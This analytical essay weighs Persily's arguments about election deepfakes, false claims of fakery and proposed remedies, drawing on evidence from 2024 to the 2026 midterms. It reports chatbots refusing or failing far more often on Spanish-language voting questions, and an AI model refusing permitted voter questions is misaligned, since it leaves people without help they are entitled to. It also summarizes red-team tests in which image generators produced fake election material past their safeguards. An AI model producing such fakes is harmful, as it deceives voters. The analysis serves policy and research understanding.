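When people had read about a politician's scandal, calling the story fake protected the politician's support better than apologizing or staying silent. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) describes a study in which 44% of people who saw no claim that the story was fake said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw the claim. Even members of the opposing party were affected.

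Politicians' claims of misinformation mostly failed against video. The exception was one study in which an appeal to supporters helped to discredit a filmed scandal. This fits poorly with Persily's argument that deepfakes make people doubt recordings, because people in the experiments largely went on believing them. Politicians could dismiss a written report as "fake news" long before anyone could fake a video. Claiming misinformation was "at least as effective" as simply denying the story, so much of the benefit may come from the denial itself.

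Schiff and colleagues point out that their result for video also applies to deepfakes. If people believe a video even after the politician in it calls it fake, an innocent politician will have the same trouble rebutting a deepfake. This suggests that, at least in 2022, a politician could have had more trouble rebutting a convincing deepfake than the public had seeing through a false denial.

The experiments also found no general fall in trust in the media after a politician called a real scandal fake, and results were mixed on whether people stopped believing the story. Some participants may have rallied behind the politician while still believing it. That would fit Persily's emphasis on partisanship better than his account of spreading doubt. But each participant saw very few such claims, and years of them might have a different effect.

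The experiments are also old by the standards of AI video. The most recent of the five suggested that false claims that something is a deepfake might work better as people learn more about deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues add that raising awareness can itself increase distrust, which is close to Persily's argument about panic. They found some evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend, though only among people who see the fact check and trust it.

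### Were false denials more common than successful deception?

Persily gave no count to support his claim that false denials were "more ubiquitous" in 2024 than deepfakes that deceived voters, and none seems to exist. Kapoor and Narayanan call the liar's dividend a real danger but didn't count cases of it. Two of the Schiff study's researchers work at a Purdue laboratory that keeps a database of political deepfakes. It is useful for tracking fakes but can't be used to measure how often politicians dismiss real content as fake.

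The comparison is also uneven because Persily counts a denial whenever a politician makes one, but counts a deepfake only if it deceives people and has an effect. WIRED's list has 39 deceptive uses of AI, successful or not, but nobody has assembled a similar count of false denials from the same elections. There are no reliable figures for how often either deepfakes or denials succeed. Trump's claim about the crowd may have persuaded as few people as the typical deepfake did.

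Counting how often true content is dismissed as fake would be difficult, because researchers would first have to establish that the disputed material was real, and experts sometimes can't. Schiff and colleagues mention sex videos that allegedly showed a Malaysian deputy minister and a Brazilian governor. People continued to argue over whether the videos were deepfakes.

Denials of true content can do serious harm even when they are rare. In Gabon, an official video showed the president in good health, and the allegation that it was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup. It is hard to find a deepfake from 2024 with consequences as serious. The Gabon case supports Persily's view that doubt can be more dangerous than deception, but not his claim about which was more common.

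### Better tools and slower harms

An obvious objection to Persily is that the evidence from 2024 covers only the AI tools available then. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) presents an analysis from *Just Security*, a law and policy journal, that made a version of this objection before the midterms. *Just Security* was concerned that the threat was growing even though the "first AI election" hadn't turned out as predicted.

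Kapoor and Narayanan had already replied that people made similar predictions when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and when Meta released LLaMA in 2023. In 1912, fears about retouched photographs led to a bill in Congress that would have criminalized editing a person's photograph without consent. They argue that better tools don't create more demand for lies or make it easier to reach people who disagree.

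More recent evidence shows that quality is no longer much of a barrier. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes moved opinion as effectively as real media and viewers rated them as equally or more credible. This weakens any argument that voters will spot the fakes. It doesn't refute the argument about demand, since a fake that works as well as a real video still has to reach viewers who might change their minds. The study also gives Persily some support, because if people can't tell the two apart, a politician has a better chance of passing off a real video as fake than in the experiments of 2020 to 2022.

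Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, think attention should move to slower changes. They predict that efforts to replace political communication with AI may erode representative democracy, that wealth and power may become so concentrated that only the appearance of democracy remains, and that economic trends in media and technology may further weaken trustworthy sources of information. We would learn little about any of these from an election with no successful deepfakes. The last bears directly on Persily's argument, because voters need someone competent to check suspicious clips. If local newsrooms close for lack of money, people may have only partisan sources even if nobody panics about AI.

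### The 2026 midterms

AI fakes were much more prominent in the 2026 campaign, and many came openly from candidates and political groups. By June, attack ads that put candidates in invented scenes were "everywhere", according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. PolitiFact reported that Citizens for Sanity, a Trump-aligned group, posted six ads with AI-generated content about him within several days. In one he appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist", and in another he sings in a dress.

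Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, released an ad in which a realistic AI Talarico delivered some of his most controversial statements. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that the ad drew on real remarks but changed some of the wording and removed some of the context. The ad is hard to classify as true or false because a viewer might correctly learn roughly what Talarico thinks but wrongly believe that she has watched him say it. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, told KEYT that even if a candidate's old posts are real, seeing him read them aloud "lands differently" and can reasonably count as deceptive.

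Other fakes were plainly deceptive. In October a video showed a man who claimed to be a former student of Talarico's, but the real Zyon Lewis said he wasn't the man in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Republicans were targets too. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) found that AI had produced a clip of the vice president pleading with voters and admitting that "things are bad". At a summit, Vance really had asked for "another chance", so somebody who learned only that the clip was fake might wrongly conclude that he had never said it.

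Commenting on the campaign in September, Persily told Walker that duping people isn't the main harm from AI-made media. He worried more about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. He also said that the more artificial media people consume, the less able they will be to tell true from false, "and also the less that they might care". In 2024 he had mostly blamed exaggerated alarm for the loss of trust, but here he blames the synthetic media itself. If he is right, deepfakes and distrust aren't really rival dangers, and fewer deepfakes would mean less distrust.

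In the same article, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said that voters who know an ad is synthetic may still feel worse about a politician after watching him do something bad. Persily's 2024 test, whether a fake deceived people into changing their votes, would miss this effect. It would also miss any such effect from a 2024 video in which the Indonesian party Golkar used AI to have Suharto, a dictator who died in 2008, endorse its candidates. The video could affect viewers' feelings even if they knew he was dead.

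It is still unclear whether the 2026 ads worked. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that their effect on turnout was an open question in September. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton's ad might backfire because voters on both sides distrust AI. Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that legal threats over such ads had begun by October, so some of the people involved evidently thought the ads did damage.

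Early assessments of the election add little evidence. The technology journalist Casey Newton used the headline "The AI election that wasn't" a week before polling day, and published *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (2026) on election day. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarizes a meeting of researchers held just before the vote. Survey data presented there showed that election officials worried about AI-generated content undermining public trust, which they regard as their most valuable asset. The data don't establish that voters' trust fell or, if it did, that deepfakes were to blame.

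The clearest false alarm came from Oregon. In October, a video of Nafisa Fai, a Washington County commissioner and candidate, spread nationwide. It showed an upside-down American flag behind her as she spoke at an event in Minnesota. Oregon Democrats condemned the video as a deepfake, and the Oregon Journalism Project reported that it was one. *Altered video of Oregon county commissioner candidate goes viral nationwide* (Rosenberg, 2026), another outlet's reprint of that story, linked the supposed deepfake to calls for Fai's deportation and a confrontation after a candidates' forum. The Oregon Journalism Project later retracted the story, which had used a manipulated image as evidence, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026).

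The Democrats may have sincerely believed that the video was fake, so this isn't necessarily a case of the liar's dividend. But it is close to what Persily had warned about. In a campaign full of deepfakes, a party and a news outlet both accepted without good evidence that a damaging video was a deepfake. The correction came within about a day of the reprint, but voters who saw only the first story would still have had a reason to disbelieve the video.

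## Which rules and company policies does Persily favour, and how have such measures fared?

Persily's January 2024 slides end with proposed remedies, starting with transparency. He wanted to know who uses AI tools in politics and how, including people who run open models or reach a developer's model through other software. He encouraged watermarks and labels on AI-generated content, but called banning AI tools from politics "a fool's errand". He also wanted auditors to check models for accuracy and for political and racial bias, and favoured curbing the use of chatbots for critical facts such as where to vote.

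Most of these measures would let campaigns use AI as long as others can see what they are doing. This fits Persily's view that honest actors also gain from AI. But disclosure depends on cooperation, which propagandists have no reason to give.

### Rules for political advertisements

Persily said on Stanford Engineering's podcast in December 2024 that regulating AI in political advertisements "seems like low hanging fruit". He also thought it sensible to require disclosure when a cloned voice might deceive people. He didn't describe what an advertising law should contain, and such details have mattered a great deal in court.

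In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, an opinion piece against broad laws, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) count 31 states with laws on election deepfakes. Their main example is California, where AB 2839 applied to "materially deceptive" content that was "digitally created or modified". The law covered the period from 120 days before an election to 60 days after, and almost anyone who received the content could sue.

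A federal court blocked California's law in 2024 and permanently struck it down in 2025. American courts are skeptical of laws that restrict political speech because of its content, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* that the First Amendment generally protects even lies. California therefore had to show that its law was narrowly tailored. The court found that it wasn't, because it also covered parody and satire. The court also thought that counterspeech, or answering false claims with true ones, would serve the state's purpose while restricting less speech. A court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026.

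If Persily is right that press coverage gives an obscure fake an audience, then counterspeech, the court's alternative, works best against fakes that many voters have already seen. That is hardly a reason to ban obscure fakes, though, since by his account they do little harm.

Texas still has a narrower law, from 2019. It covers only fabricated video of a real person doing something that never happened, made within 30 days of an election with intent both to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Nobody has yet brought the kind of challenge against it that defeated California's law, and a Texas appeals court struck down a broader provision of the same statute. The law's survival is therefore only weak evidence that narrow bans are constitutional.

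Powers Gardner and Cleland write that courts have generally been more receptive to disclosure rules than to bans, which favors the kind of law Persily emphasizes. They disagree with him about singling out AI, and would apply the same transparency rules to an ad whether a person or an algorithm made it. A rule that covers only AI would miss cheap fakes, which were much more common than AI fakes in 2024, while a rule for all edited media would require labels even on ordinary retouching. Lawmakers could require labels only on deceptive edits, but then somebody would have to decide what counts as deceptive, which was much of California's difficulty.

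Even if courts uphold a labelling requirement, the labels may do little for voters. Cailin O'Connor pointed out that viewers may think worse of a politician after watching a fabricated scene, even when it is labelled as fake. Labels should help more when the deception works only if people don't know the content is fake, as with a cloned voice on the telephone.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The robocall with President Biden's cloned voice reached thousands of New Hampshire voters days before the January 2024 primary and urged them to save their vote for November. Persily suggests in his slides that existing laws might already cover such calls, and this case tested that idea with mixed results.

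The Federal Communications Commission fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million under existing rules against caller-ID spoofing (making a call appear to come from someone else's number). New Hampshire charged him under its laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every state charge in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the laws didn't apply because the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary and Biden wasn't a declared candidate on the ballot.

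Neither argument concerned AI. A law requiring labels on synthetic audio would have given prosecutors another charge, but it probably wouldn't have protected the voters, because someone trying to keep people from voting won't label the voice as fake. A rule against lying about how and when to vote would address the harm more directly, and it would apply equally to a cloned voice and a hired impersonator. The court that struck down California's law suggested that a narrow rule on the mechanics of voting could be constitutional.

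### Watermarks and detection

Watermarking embeds a signal in AI output so that software can detect its origin. Many companies also rely on metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. Persily encouraged watermarking and disclosure, but he thought both were technically difficult and wasn't certain they would make a difference "at the speed necessary".

His doubt is easier to assess step by step. The developer has to add the mark, the mark has to survive copying, somebody has to look for it, and voters have to learn the result before they vote. *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024) describes problems with the first two steps. Many models add no watermark, and taking a screenshot of an image can remove its metadata. Harper, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights advocacy group, still recommended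 watermarks as one technique among several.

Detection tools that don't need metadata had trouble recognizing images from other companies' generators. OpenAI's tool recognized 98% of images from its own generator, DALL-E, but only 5% to 10% of those from a competitor such as Midjourney. If half of all fakes came from DALL-E and half from Midjourney, the tool would catch a little over half of them, but a propagandist who knew this would use Midjourney to avoid detection.

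California has since legislated on the first step. Its AI Transparency Act requires companies to label the images they generate with origin data and to offer the public free detection tools. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran a series of tests before the midterms. Ahmed (2026), who works there, reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots weren't checking images for the labels after the act took effect. A voter who asked a chatbot whether a picture was real therefore usually wouldn't have benefited from the label.

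Watermarks are also better suited to catching fakes than to stopping people from dismissing real recordings as fake, which worries Persily more. A mark can show that a picture came from an AI model, but a missing mark doesn't prove that the picture is real, because so many models don't add one. Even if watermarking were widespread, a politician could still claim that a true recording came from an unmarked open model, so much of the liar's dividend would remain.

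### Company promises and the platforms' retreat

In February 2024, technology companies announced an accord in Munich on deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. Their promises included investing in watermarking and other ways of recording where content comes from. Harper lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Adobe, Meta and Google among the AI developers that joined.

The accord relied on platforms to act on what developers marked. A month earlier, Persily had described the industry as moving away from that kind of work. He thought Twitter's transformation into X had made weaker moderation more acceptable at other platforms and reduced their cooperation on new threats. Companies had cut their election teams after investigations, lawsuits and their own mistakes, which he said included their handling of the Hunter Biden laptop story. Some had moved politics out of their newsfeeds. Companies also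 faced legal uncertainty from Florida and Texas laws against platform bias and from the European Union's Digital Services Act.

The federal government later cut its support for election officials as well. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the federal cybersecurity agency had ended much of the training and free services it once gave them and withdrawn its support for sharing information about threats. Norden said many officials would now refuse federal help because they no longer trust the government.

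By mid-2024 the main AI developers had adopted some election policies. Several had announced limits on what their chatbots would answer about elections, although Harper cites studies in which models still relayed harmful content. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let users report bad answers. Anthropic published results from its own tests of questions about election administration. Meta and Google kept dated versions of their main policies but not of those specific to Llama and Gemini, which made it harder for outsiders to tell what the rules had been at a given time.

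Harper made 22 recommendations to developers that July. Several match Persily's, including regular reports on deceptive use and access to usage data for researchers. But Harper also wanted developers to prohibit political campaigning with their tools, at least in the short term, which is close to what Persily had called a fool's errand. Both accept that AI could help a challenger compete with a richer incumbent, but Harper gave more weight to uncertainty about misuse. Harper was concerned about software that generates mass challenges to voter registrations, which election offices then have to review. Harper was also concerned about messages tailored to individual voters, although later experiments found that tailoring adds little persuasion.

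Persily has the better argument about enforcement. Campaigns can switch to open models, and by 2026 most political consultants in one survey used AI every week. Some of Harper's narrower bans look more practical. For example, Meta or Google could disable the AI features in its advertising tools when an advertiser declares an ad political. As Harper concedes, this wouldn't stop advertisers who lie about whether an ad is political.

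The panel of developers that Persily moderated at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center in November 2024 also discussed company policies. Brennan Center tests that ran from February to August 2026 give some idea of how company safeguards have fared since. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every image, audio and video tool tested produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots then failed to recognize the fakes as AI-generated, even when they had made the images themselves.

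The researchers repeated the image tests in October on six generators. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report that only OpenAI showed real safety improvements. Its ChatGPT now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

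NewsGuard's test of OpenAI had worse results. *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new image generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This may be compatible with the Brennan Center's findings, because the Brennan Center's prompts were about election fraud and NewsGuard's were about candidates, and a safeguard against one kind of falsehood might not cover the other.

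These tests show that commercial safeguards wouldn't have been much of an obstacle to someone who wanted to make a fake, but they don't measure how many voters saw one made with these tools. Developers can still act after someone misuses their tools. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 of the stories with news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them. OpenAI could investigate because the operatives used its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no company would have had records of what they wrote, which is why Persily's wish to know who uses AI and how is so hard to fulfill.

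### Chatbots and voting information

Persily doesn't explain in his slides why chatbots should be limited in answering questions about polling places in particular. A likely reason is that these questions have a right answer, election officials know it, and a voter given a wrong answer may find out too late to vote.

Evidence of the problem already existed when he spoke. A workshop that month tested five chatbots on voting questions, and four answered that Nevadans couldn't register in the last weeks before an election, although the state had allowed registration on election day since 2019, according to Fortune (2024).

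Nix (2026) reports in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that by September 2026 Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more willing to answer questions about the midterms. Nix cites a study in which nearly a third of the chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

The largest test of the campaign came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they tested what people actually ask. In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated on some fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required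 step.

Error rates varied widely around the average. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. NPR reported the companies' replies in November. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit responded that it had found comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

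*The Washington Post* gave six chatbots a harder task, writing voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Missouri race for the US Senate that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply reliable election data, but their chatbots still made significant errors. The chatbots often relied on websites whose incorrect information appeared to come from AI.

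Chatbots did much better at rejecting conspiracy theories. In the Brennan Center's tests, all six consistently declined to endorse false claims, such as those about rigged voting machines, even when researchers pressed them. Companies seem to have prepared more thoroughly for disinformation than for ordinary questions about deadlines and ballots.

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, offers the main argument against strict limits. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he asked what voters would do instead of using AI tools, since few will spend hours researching at the county clerk's office. He would have recommended an ordinary internet search a year earlier, but he thought the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

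Refusing to answer also has drawbacks, and they don't affect all voters equally. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A better way to carry out Persily's proposal might be to have the chatbot send people to the official source, as Harper recommended. States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026, and found that the chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

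### Outside auditors

Persily's most ambitious proposal is a market of independent auditors for AI models, like the auditors who check companies' accounts. At the Hoover Institution in September 2024, he said AI companies shouldn't be the only ones "checking their own homework". If a company claims its model isn't biased, he argued, an independent party should have to validate the claim. He called this light-touch regulation.

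Persily prefers auditors to government inspectors because he doubts that governments can hire enough experts. Companies 15 minutes from Stanford were offering its 22-year-old AI graduates $250,000 a year, and his center struggled to steer them into public service. He was skeptical of the European approach for the same reason, since its detailed rules require officials who can enforce them. The European Union also had to rewrite its AI Act late in the process because earlier drafts didn't deal with generative AI. On the podcast, he accepted that it was fair to criticize regulation because it can hold a country back in competition with others, but he thought that leaving technologists entirely free would invite "real risk".

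Under Persily's plan, AI companies would pay the auditors, and regulators would set rules against conflicts of interest, which he admitted "are always problems". The companies' money would let auditors compete for expensive experts, but it would also create the conflict. If developers can choose their auditor and one firm has a reputation for passing nearly everybody, they have a reason to hire that firm, and its competitors have a reason to become more lenient. A regulator could assign auditors or inspect samples of their work, but then the government would need some of the expertise that Persily says it lacks. His argument still has some force, because the government would need far fewer experts than if it audited every model itself.

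Auditors would also need an agreed standard. The chatbot tests of 2026 were in effect informal outside audits, and their error rates differed widely. Gardner reports at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed. The two groups tested different chatbots with different questions months apart, so both may be right. But a company that could choose its own auditor and test could easily get a favourable result.

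Auditing is also difficult because the same model can behave differently in different products, as Anthropic's reply about its developer interface suggests. An auditor therefore has to test the products voters use, and test them again when companies change them. ChatGPT's switch to cartoons and the loss of Gemini's visible watermark both happened within months.

Facts about voting would be a good first subject for audits, because auditors can compare each answer with the official rules. Political bias would be harder to audit, because no model can be neutral by every standard.

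The plan works least well for open models. An auditor can examine the version that a developer releases, but a hobbyist who publishes a modified version won't pay for another audit. If the law required one, the cost would favor the largest companies. Eugene Volokh similarly told Persily that if copyright law made AI companies pay $5 billion to license their training data, OpenAI and Google could afford it but most new competitors couldn't.
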